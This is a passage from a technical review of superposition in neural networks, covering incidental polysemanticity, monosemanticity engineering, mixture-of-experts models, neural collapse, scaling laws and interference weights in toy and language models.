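They also trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). All of their own networks showed the same general pattern. At mild sparsity, a feature switched suddenly between being dropped and having a dedicated dimension, while at high sparsity the change was gradual. In the 2022 autoencoder, the capacity of the varied feature stayed near 1/2 over a large region, presumably because it belonged to an antipodal pair. When the autoencoder had six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the others shared dimensions, which never happened in the summing network.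 So the blocks depend on the network's task as well as its activation function, and neither model reliably shows how a real layer arranges its features.

### Two features on one neuron by chance

In all of this theory, features stop sharing dimensions once there is one for each feature. But *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that a neuron can carry several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity, and a forum post titled *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism and the first experiments.

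The network resembles the 2022 toy model, but has no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations, which favours using few neurons for each feature.

One perfect solution gives each feature its own neuron. Another puts two features on the same neuron with opposite signs, as an antipodal pair. The loss is the same in both solutions, so the starting weights decide which one the network reaches:

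1. At the start, each feature has small random weights to all m neurons. The pull towards length 1 increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every nonzero weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start.
2. Any two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m.
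3. If the two weights have the same sign, the features have a positive overlap. The resulting repulsion pushes one or both of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and there is no repulsion, so both features stay.

There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{d^2}{4m} .$$

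The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed this formula, including the factor of 1/4. The formula predicts about 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. So even a network with 16 neurons per feature has a few shared neurons. Collisions disappear only when the width is on the order of d², which for 10,000 features would mean tens of millions of neurons.

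The penalty distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Without it, any rotation of a solution would work equally well, and nothing would concentrate a feature on one neuron. Few modern networks use this penalty, but Lecomte et al. found that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

A more serious limitation is that no two features are ever active together in the training data, so training never penalises an antipodal pair. One reader predicted in a comment on the post that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features co-occurred often enough and training ran long enough. The reply was that most unrelated features co-occur very rarely in practice, but that the effect of co-occurrence should be measured.

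### Choosing between solutions with the same loss

If the course of training can cause sharing, a different course might prevent it. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this on features that do co-occur. They used 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so eight were active on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions, and a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons followed by a linear map had to recover them. The features therefore interfered in the layer's input, but the layer had twice as many neurons as features.

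They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response, meaning the sum of its activations to each feature presented alone. Networks trained with different learning rates all reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to a large fraction of the features. That doesn't look like the pairwise collisions above, so unnecessary sharing seems to arise in more than one way.

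The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably help filter out interference from other features. The researchers therefore started training with the biases near −1. No neuron fires at first with such biases, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, they added a small decay that moved the biases towards zero until the neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. With this procedure, all learning rates led to highly monosemantic networks, with a slightly lower loss than before. About 64 polysemantic neurons remained even in the best cases.

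Monosemanticity thus didn't reduce accuracy in this task. In another task, computing absolute values, more monosemantic networks even had lower losses, but a negative starting bias no longer produced them reliably unless it was combined with a high learning rate or less weight decay.

Jermyn and colleagues found that layers with more neurons were more monosemantic but took more computation, and their simple attempts to save computation with sparse weights raised the loss substantially. The result also no longer holds when p reaches 1/8. At that point, inputs have an average of 64 active features, as many as the compressed input has dimensions, and more polysemanticity becomes unavoidable.

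### Splitting neurons without adding weights

The forum post on incidental polysemanticity suggests repairing a shared neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights, and continuing training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a related procedure, but to find out whether more neurons would improve accuracy if the number of nonzero weights stayed the same.

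They first trained a network for 25 epochs. They then split each neuron into two or four sub-neurons, dividing its inputs among them so that no two shared an input. Splitting duplicates some output weights, so they removed the smallest weights until the network had as many as before. They then trained both the split network and the original for another 25 epochs.

In the simplest experiment, the network had to decide whether at least one of eight clauses was true, where a clause is true if four particular input variables are all 1. The original eight-neuron network reached 78.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when each sub-neuron received whole clauses, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

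Random splitting helps because two clauses on one neuron interfere only if all eight of their variables are present. Each variable goes to a given half with probability about 1/2, so all eight end up there with probability about 1/256. Splitting also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of interfering pairs falls by a factor of 128 rather than 256. But the split can also separate the variables of a single clause. With eight neurons, a clause has only about a 60% chance of staying whole in at least one sub-neuron, which may be why the informed split worked better.

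Splitting raised the total feature capacity and made the weight vectors of different neurons less similar, and both changes accompanied the gains in accuracy. On image classification, splitting helped most in narrow networks, where it sometimes doubled the accuracy. There, grouping related inputs worked no better than random splitting, probably because the grouping method didn't find the true features. Having more neurons wasn't enough by itself, since sub-neurons with overlapping inputs generally did worse at the same number of weights.

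Kong and colleagues attribute their results to reduced superposition. But in the eight-clause experiment, the original network had one neuron for each clause. A neuron with four positive weights and a suitable negative bias detects its clause exactly, so eight neurons could have solved the task. The 78.7% therefore seems to reflect training that failed to find a good arrangement, more than too few neurons. Larger gains in narrower networks don't show that superposition was the cause either, because chance collisions also become more common as the width falls. All the networks were small, and none was a transformer.

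### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each input to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more neurons than it uses on any one input. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would show less superposition than dense models, which use all their neurons on every input.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction by turning the 2022 autoencoder into a mixture of experts. In one comparison with 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten features, and three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense network represented the most features per dimension,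 and that ratio fell towards one as the researchers split the same dimensions among more experts.

The prediction held, but the dense network also had a lower loss, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08 at each level of sparsity. This gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. So at equal total size, the experts had less interference partly because they did less useful sharing. The abrupt boundaries of the 2022 phase diagrams also disappeared. When p was between about 0.3 and 0.5, experts varied between dropping a feature, giving it a shared dimension and giving it a dimension of its own, apparently because these options had similar losses.

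*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares how well small sets of neurons in real language models reveal whether a concept is present. In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger set, while in dense models single neurons did much worse. This fits the prediction, but a single-neuron test measures whether concepts line up with neurons, so features rotated away from the neuron axes would do badly even without superposition.

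### Telling scarcity from accident

Neuron responses alone can't show why neurons are shared. Besides rotation, the forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists two other ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may use a compositional code that has no separate features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that some of the measured mixing may come from vocabulary, because the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts may share a word form. A neuron that responds to both the clothing and the sporting sense of "tie" may just be detecting the word.

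The clearest sign that dimensions are scarce is the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can read back accurately, which Shi and colleagues use to measure superposition. If that number is above one, some directions must overlap, regardless of how the network was trained. If it is below one, features may still share dimensions, but they didn't have to.

If features share neurons while capacity goes unused, that suggests the sharing is accidental. In the theory of Scherlis and colleagues, the best network uses all its capacity, so features share only when their capacities add up to m, the number of dimensions. In the collision experiment with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons carry two features and another 64 carry none, so the capacities add up to only about 192 of a possible 256.

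Widening the layer should also help distinguish the two causes. Sharing caused by scarcity should stop once there is a dimension for every feature, while chance collisions only halve each time the width doubles. With 256 features, widening the layer from 256 to 512 neurons should still leave about 32 shared neurons.

Researchers can also keep the width fixed and change the training. If sharing disappears and the loss stays the same, as Jermyn and colleagues found, the sharing wasn't necessary. In the 2022 toy model, by contrast, penalising the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. When features differ in importance, retraining from a new random start gives a further hint about why they share dimensions. Under scarcity, the same important features should get their own dimensions in each run, whereas chance collisions should involve different features each time.

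Most of these tests require listing the features or training the model repeatedly, which is easy for a toy model but hard for a large one. The forum post on incidental polysemanticity leaves open whether the final weights alone are enough to distinguish the two causes.

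## Output layers with more classes than dimensions, and the scaling of loss

In most layers of a trained network, nobody knows which features are present or what their directions are. The final layer of a classifier is an exception because it has one weight vector for each class, and the network scores a class by taking the inner product of the last hidden activations h with that vector. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use output layers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* because the directions can be read from the weights and each one has a known label. The labels are classes such as "truck" in an image classifier, and in a language model they are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model can output next.

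Output layers often have more classes than dimensions. The image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

### Neural collapse

A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Even when the network classifies every training image correctly, this loss stays above zero and greater confidence still lowers it, so training often continues long after that point.

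Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last layer in this late phase. They trained three types of image classifier on seven standard datasets with equally many images per class. As training went on, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

- The activations for training images of the same class became nearly identical.
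- The class means (the average activations for each class, minus the average over all classes) approached equal lengths and equal angles.
- The classifier's weight vectors became proportional to the class means.
- On test images, the classifier's decisions increasingly agreed with the rule of choosing the class with the nearest mean.

For K classes, the cosine between any two class means approached −1/(K − 1), so the means formed a simplex. Part of this result follows from subtracting the overall average from the class means, which makes them add up to zero. K vectors of equal length that add up to zero always have an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), so the finding for the means is that every pair had nearly the same cosine. The weight vectors approached the same value without this subtraction, so for them the value itself is also a finding.

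The loss explains why a simplex is a good arrangement. Suppose that all weight vectors have length 1, and that the activations for class k point along $w_k$ with length s. The loss on an image of class k is then

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-s\,(1 - \langle w_j, w_k \rangle)}\Big) .$$

This expression is convex in the overlaps, so for a given average overlap it is lowest when all overlaps are equal. It also falls as the average falls, and the average can't go below −1/(K − 1). The simplex has equal overlaps and reaches that lower bound, so it minimizes the expression.

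In the 2022 toy model, the loss on inputs with one active feature stopped pushing features apart at 90 degrees. A softmax loss keeps pushing classes apart past 90 degrees, because softmax compares scores and a negative score for a wrong class is better than a score of zero. The final angle is 120 degrees for three classes, 96 degrees for ten, and barely more than 90 degrees for 1,000.

Test accuracy also rose during the late phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median gain across all 21 was about 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, the largest dataset, where one network lost 2.7 points. The collapse and the gains happened at the same time, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

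### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex of K directions needs K − 1 dimensions. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) asked what replaces the simplex when there are too many classes for the available dimensions. They studied networks that keep all activations and weight vectors at length 1 and divide the scores by a small number τ, the temperature, before the softmax, as face recognition systems often do.

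A low temperature τ makes the loss depend mostly on the highest-scoring wrong class. If the correct class scores higher than a wrong class by a margin g, that wrong class contributes a term $e^{-g/\tau}$ to the sum inside the logarithm. At τ = 1/30, which practitioners have used, a wrong class with a margin of 0.5 contributes 20 times as much as one with a margin of 0.6. As τ goes to zero, minimising the loss becomes the same as maximising the smallest margin over all images and all wrong classes.

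For fixed weight vectors, the largest margin class k can have over all the other classes at once is the distance from $w_k$ to the convex hull of the other weight vectors (the set of all their weighted averages). The best arrangement of weight vectors maximizes the smallest of these distances, and Jiang and colleagues call it a softmax code.

In a plane, K evenly spaced directions are a softmax code, and each lies at a distance of 1 − cos(360°/K) from the hull of the others. That distance is 1.5 for three classes, 1 for four, 0.69 for five and 0.002 for a hundred. In m dimensions, the largest achievable minimum distance is exactly 1 for any number of classes from m + 2 to 2m, and directions taken from a set of m antipodal pairs can reach it. By Rankin's theorem, this is also the range in which directions can avoid positive overlap but cannot form a simplex. Beyond 2m the exact answer is mostly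 unknown, but bounds in the paper show that the number of dimensions needed for a given distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so millions of faces can share 512 dimensions.

A more familiar aim, known as the Tammes problem, is to maximise the distance between the two closest directions, which is the same as minimising the greatest overlap. The two aims aren't obviously equivalent, since a direction could be far from every other one and still lie close to an average of several. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that they always have the same solutions, but prove this only when there are two dimensions or at most m + 1 classes.

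Their theorems on neural collapse are about the best possible solution in the limit of zero temperature:

1. The weight vectors form a softmax code.
2. All activations of a class coincide, provided that the class is not a "rattler", meaning one whose distance from the rest exceeds the minimum. A rattler has room to move without affecting the smallest margin.
3. If neither problem's solutions have rattlers, every optimal solution aligns the activations with their weight vectors exactly when the softmax code and the Tammes problem have the same solutions.

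The proofs also assume that the classes are equally common and that the network can place each image's activations anywhere on the sphere. This "unconstrained features" assumption leaves out the work of the earlier layers. A theorem about the best solution also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it. In the toy model, for example, the training runs didn't produce hexagons.

Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only ten dimensions in its last hidden layer on a dataset with 100 classes. At low temperatures, the smallest distance came close to the optimum, each class's activations gathered at a point and aligned with that class's weights, and test accuracy was high. At higher temperatures, the network ended further from a softmax code and classified test images less accurately.

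All pairs of directions in a simplex are equally far apart, so it doesn't matter which class gets which direction. In a softmax code, some pairs are closer than others. Jiang and colleagues illustrated this with four classes in a plane: automobile, truck, cat and dog. The optimal directions form a square, so any of the other three classes could be opposite cat. In all five training runs, the network placed cat and dog next to each other. When the researchers fixed the directions in advance with cat opposite dog, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two choices. All three arrangements have the same geometry and the same smallest margin, so the spread of the directions doesn't determine how well a network performs.

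### What is different in a language model

Next-token prediction is a classification task, but it breaks most of these assumptions. Some tokens are many thousands of times more common than others. A context can also have more than one correct continuation, such as "cats" or "dogs" after "I like". The loss therefore can't reach zero, and the activations after "I like" can't point in the direction of a single token. Interchangeable tokens also tend to end up closer together than they would in an even spread.

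*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) found that the properties of neural collapse develop as language models get larger and train longer, and that this goes along with better performance on new text. The models move towards the ideal arrangement, but the obstacles above give reason to doubt that a language model would ever reach it.

Even a partial spread may affect the loss, though. As language models get larger, their loss falls approximately as a power law, a pattern called a neural scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that interference between overlapping directions is an important part of the reason.

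### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues started from the 2022 toy model and gave its features unequal frequencies. In most experiments, feature i is active with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha} ,$$

so a larger α means that frequencies fall more steeply from the most common feature to the rarest. One feature is active per input on average, with a value between 0 and 2. They trained networks of different widths on either 1,000 or 10,240 features and fitted the final loss to $m^{-\beta}$.

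They changed the amount of superposition without changing the data by using weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. With enough weight decay, rare features don't get a direction. They also ran the rule in reverse, pulling the length of every feature direction towards 1 at each step, which kept rare features from disappearing. They counted a feature as represented if the length of its direction was above 1/2. The network represents about m features in weak superposition, mainly the most frequent ones, and all features in strong superposition.

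The loss in the weak case comes from features that are active but have no direction. If the network stores the m most frequent features perfectly and outputs 0 for the rest, the loss is

$$\frac{4}{3} \sum_{i > m} p_i ,$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. If α is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha - 1)}$. At α = 1.2, doubling the width would then reduce the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss. The trained networks matched this calculation closely, with slightly higher losses because they didn't store exactly the m most frequent features.

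Strong superposition gave lower losses that were much less sensitive to the data. In the experiments with 10,240 features, β was 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law frequencies with α = 1.2, 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall exponentially, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall linearly. In each case, doubling the width roughly halved the loss.

### From overlap to loss

When many more than m directions are spread evenly in m dimensions, their mean squared overlap is close to 1/m. A single active feature with value v therefore causes a squared error of order v²/m in a typical reading of another feature.

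This accounts for the exponent, but the loss would be too large because it includes errors from so many other features. With 10,240 features spread evenly in 1,024 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to at least 9. If half of the overlaps are positive, a plain ReLU leaves false readings whose squares add up to about 4.5v², whereas outputting zero for every feature would give a squared error of only v².

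The biases solve this problem. Suppose that no overlap exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$, here 1/32. Values go up to 2, so a false reading is at most 1/16, and a bias of −1/16 removes it. The bias also lowers the correct reading by 1/16, which adds at most 1/256, or 4/m, to the loss per active feature. The loss is again proportional to 1/m, but now with a small constant. Trained networks have less uniform overlaps, but Liu and colleagues expect biases of this order, and argue that the bias and the ReLU leave the exponent unchanged.

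Increasing the number of active features raises the loss without changing the exponent. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was approximately proportional to the average number of active features. In the wide networks studied in *Emergent phases of superposition*, it grew roughly with the square of that number.

### When frequencies fall steeply

Above α = 1.5, the exponent in strong superposition was no longer 1. It rose with α, roughly as 2(α − 1).

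Liu and colleagues explain this with two groups of features. In their trained networks, the lengths of the directions clustered on either side of 1. The frequent features were longer, and their mean squared overlap was close to the square of the Welch bound. There were roughly m²/2 of them, which is about the largest number of real directions that can form an equiangular tight frame. The rare features were shorter, with larger overlaps that in some cases hardly shrank with width. If the rare features account for most of the loss, it should follow their total frequency:

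$$\sum_{i > m^2/2} p_i \;\propto\; m^{-2(\alpha - 1)} .$$

Across the experiments the measured exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1).

That rule is odd because, if the loss is the sum of a part that falls as 1/m and a part that falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$, the part that falls more slowly should dominate in wide networks, and the exponent should be the smaller of the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the loss between the groups so that the total follows the faster decline. They describe the rule as an observation and say they can't predict the transition.

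Dividing the features into two groups may also be too simple. Further networks were wide enough for every feature to belong to the frequent group, so the explanation predicts an exponent of 1 for every α. The exponent was about 1 when α was small, but it rose somewhat when α was large, by less than 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues think that a feature's share of the space probably shrinks gradually as the feature becomes less frequent.

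### The fit to language models

To compare the toy model with real systems, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its weight vector in the output layer as the feature's direction. They used four families of openly available language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They made four measurements:

| Quantity | What they measured | Result |
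|---|---|---|
| Length of token directions | Shortest, longest and average in each model | None is zero, and the average hardly depends on width |
| Overlap | Mean squared cosine over all pairs of tokens | Roughly 1/m, but noisy, with no line fitted |
| Token frequency | Counts in four text collections, with each family's own tokens | Power law with α close to 1 |
| Loss | Average on the same four text collections | β = 0.91 ± 0.04 |

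Liu and colleagues classify all these models as being in strong superposition, because every token has a direction and tokens far outnumber dimensions. With α close to 1, the toy model then predicts β = 1.

Losses in language models don't approach zero as width increases, because text is partly unpredictable. The fit therefore has the form

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\beta}} + L_0 ,$$

with the same C and β for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. Liu and colleagues also derived an exponent for Chinchilla, a set of models from an influential study of scaling. The part of Chinchilla's loss that depends on size falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06 for the loss against width.

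The toy model uses squared error and language models use cross-entropy, so comparing their losses takes another step. Suppose the final activations point exactly at the correct token. Expanding the cross-entropy for small overlaps then gives one term in the overlaps and one in their squares. Liu and colleagues argue that the first term reflects which tokens can replace each other and hardly depends on width. The second is proportional to the mean squared overlap, and so to 1/m.

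### Is interference the cause?

The exponents for language models are close to 1, although 0.91 is about two standard errors below it. But a matching exponent is weak evidence for a mechanism, because the wider models also have more layers. Liu and colleagues split the loss into a part from representation, which depends on width, and a part from processing in the layers, which depends on depth. They suggest that the two parts are of similar size in practice and fall at a similar rate. If so, we can't tell from the total's exponent how much of the loss comes from interference.

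The Chinchilla calculation has the same difficulty. It converts a known relation between loss and parameter count into one between loss and width, so any theory that gives an exponent of 0.35 for parameters also gives 0.88 for width in those models, whether or not the theory involves superposition. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier model in which loss falls as 1/m because parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, but they think this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

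An average overlap near 1/m shows that the token directions are not tightly clustered, but it does not show that training has arranged them to limit interference. Random directions would also give 1/m on average, and for 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible average is 97% of that value. Liu and colleagues had better evidence in the toy model, because when feature frequencies were similar, the overlaps varied much less from pair to pair than they would for random directions.

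Treating tokens as the features is also a large simplification. A language model presumably represents many properties that aren't tokens, such as the topic of a text or the grammatical role of a word, and their directions lie in inner layers that Liu and colleagues did not measure. The toy model's features are independent, but tokens that are plausible in the same contexts should have overlapping vectors. A vector's nonzero length shows that a token has a direction but not that a readout can recover the token, which the formal definition of superposition also requires.

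In the toy model, the clearest cases of strong superposition relied on a rule that kept directions from shrinking. Language models reach strong superposition without that rule, and Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. They suspect that cross-entropy plays a part, since giving a rare token a direction with negative overlap keeps its score low when that token is incorrect.

A stronger test would vary the width of a language model while keeping its depth and training data fixed. An even stronger test would vary the degree of superposition at a fixed width and check whether the loss changes too. Liu and colleagues suggest nGPT as a possible example. nGPT keeps activations and weight vectors at length 1 and trains faster than standard models, but it also differs from them in other ways, so its faster training could have another cause.

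### Loss over the course of training

Loss also falls as a power of training time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how superposition affects this decline. This group is different from the Chen and colleagues who studied polygons in the toy model, and it includes Gore, who also co-wrote the paper on scaling with width.

The task again has features with frequencies proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, here 1,024 of them, and the network has to output each feature multiplied by $i^{-c}$. A larger c means that rare features matter less. Without superposition, the network has one dimension per feature and learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. By time t it has learned roughly the first $t^{1/\alpha}$ features. The remaining loss comes from the others, which gives

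$$L(t) \propto t^{-(\alpha + 2c - 1)/\alpha} .$$

At α = 1.1 and c = 0, the exponent is only 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as long. Simulations matched the formula.

To study superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions along fixed random directions, trained a matrix that acts on the compressed values, and added a bias and a ReLU at the output. In the middle of training, the loss now fell approximately as 1/t for all the values of α and c they tried, so halving the loss only required training for twice as long. The exponent stayed near 1 when the network could also learn the directions. The advantage is temporary, because a compressed network eventually reaches a loss it can't reduce further, while the loss of an uncompressed one can approach zero.

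Chen and colleagues attribute the uniform behaviour to mixing. Each entry of the trained matrix affects many features, both frequent and rare, so the errors on those features fall together. At one point in training, the uncompressed network had learned roughly 400 features and barely started on the rest, while the compressed one had made progress on all 1,024.

But mixing doesn't explain why the exponent is 1. In Chen and colleagues' simplified linear calculation, random directions make every part of the matrix converge at the same rate, which produces an exponential decline instead of a power law. The exponent of 1 appeared only with the ReLU and the bias, and they say its origin is still unclear. The uncompressed network had neither, so the two networks differ in their readout as well as in the amount of superposition. An uncompressed network with the same bias and ReLU would help separate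 the two effects.

In the same experiments, at α = 1.1, the final loss fell with width as $m^{-1.30 \pm 0.01}$ towards a constant. Chen and colleagues regard this as consistent with the results of Liu and colleagues, but it is steeper than the 1/m that the toy model gives for such frequencies. Chen and colleagues' network differs from the toy model because its directions are random and it trains a matrix between compression and readout, so the exponent for width may depend on such details more than the word "robust" suggests.

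## Interference inside trained networks and their circuits

Inner layers, unlike an output layer, have no labelled directions. Researchers can still search these layers for features named in advance, or build small networks with known features and check whether large networks behave the same way.

### Word pairs that share neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 named features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, linear classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. One neuron is enough to detect a feature if a probe with k = 1 works well, but several neurons may carry the feature together if only a larger k works.

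Their evidence for superposition comes from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two tokens mean something different together than apart. They looked for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word in other contexts. For each pair, they found many neurons that separated the test examples almost perfectly. But the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a much larger body of text. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

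Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, some of them more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This can work because, by a rough calculation, only one word pair in a million would activate all three neurons if each responded to a random 1% of pairs. Word pairs also suit superposition because only one pair can end at any given position in a text, so no two are active together. In the toy model, overlap between features causes the least interference under this condition.

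These seem unlikely to be perpendicular directions that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes. Perpendicular directions can share neurons only if positive and negative products cancel in their inner product, and the nonlinearity in these layers lets almost no activation fall far below zero. Two phrases that both activate a neuron strongly therefore have a positive overlap. If each uses three neurons equally and they share one, the overlap is 1/3. This doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues did not count all the features it represents.

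Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights, starting from an idealised way to compress any number of features into two dimensions. For example, suppose 100 features lie at equal angles on a circle, and exactly one is active, with value 1. A neuron that detects one feature must not respond to the neighbouring features, whose overlap with it is 0.998. An input weight vector of length 507 and a bias of −506 achieve this. Dense packing thus requires large weights and large negative biases, and they found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers. They think these layers assemble tokens into a much larger vocabulary of phrases. The weights are weaker evidence than the word pairs, because the single-feature neurons that Jermyn and colleagues trained also had negative biases.

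Other features seemed to have neurons of their own, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in code in the language Go, and another responded to French text. Setting a single French-text neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't prove these neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to turn up in a sample.

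A probe that needs several neurons isn't proof of superposition either. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe would need all three, although none of them carries unrelated features. High probe scores can also mislead. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the test data, but in ordinary text titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section headings.

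Later evidence is mixed. The gap between single neurons and small groups of neurons in *The Expert Strikes Back* fits the idea that dense language models spread features over shared neurons. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that neurons can still be useful units of analysis.

### Interference weights

Even if researchers knew every feature in two layers, they would have trouble reading the circuit between them. To find how strongly feature j in one layer affects feature i in the next, they compute a virtual weight by multiplying the direction of feature j by the weights between the layers and by the readout vector of feature i. With d features per layer there are d² virtual weights, but layers with m dimensions have only about m² actual weights between them, so training cannot set each virtual weight independently. Some virtual weights reflect connections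 that help the network do its task. Others, called interference weights, exist only because feature directions overlap.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reinterpret the 2022 toy model as 100 small circuits, each of which should copy one input to one output, rather than as a network that stores 100 features. The ideal table of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, but the actual table is the Gram matrix $W^\top W$. With 20 dimensions, 2,000 weights determine all 10,000 virtual weights. If all directions have length 1, the lower bound on total squared overlap means that the 9,900 virtual weights that should be zero have a typical size of at least 0.2.

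They trained this network with p = 0.02 and stopped before it had fully converged, because the results then looked more like those of a real language model. They then compared it with a second network trained from a different random start. The weights on the diagonal were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not.

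The comparison used a one-layer language model from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic study that found the model's features with a sparse autoencoder. The virtual weights from these features to the output tokens showed similar patterns, both within one model and between two separately trained ones. This resemblance suggests that real models also have interference weights, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the language model's ideal weights.

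Training also limited the overlaps in some fully trained toy networks. At p = 0.25, the virtual weights clustered at the values expected for pentagons. At p = 0.001, there was no clear shape, but the interference weights never exceeded a certain value. A negative bias may explain this limit, because it removes the repulsion between features whose overlap is small.

### Telling real weights from interference

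Ignoring small weights does not always remove interference. In the language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) had real and interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network to compute ReLU(Af + v), where A is a sparse random matrix and v a constant. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and used separate weights for input and output. The real and interference weights in this network overlapped in size, but the researchers found it hard to keep this behaviour when they trained the network to convergence.

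They propose two definitions that could separate real weights from interference. In the first, researchers copy the virtual weights into a full-size network, where each can change independently, and continue training. The resulting weights are the ideal ones, and subtracting them from the original weights gives the interference. In the second, a virtual weight is real if setting it to zero raises the loss. The definitions can disagree. If a copying circuit has a virtual weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the first definition splits it into an ideal weight of 1 and interference of −0.1, while the second counts all of it as real. A practical problem with the first is that the full-size network may learn connections the original never had.

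Neither definition is practical for a whole large model, because two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore used the toy network to test indicators that take less computation, such as the size of a weight, its average effect, and how often it has an effect. They used the second definition as the reference and counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Missing many minor weights may matter less than missing one important one, and the indicators looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit the selected weights provided than by how many real weights they found.

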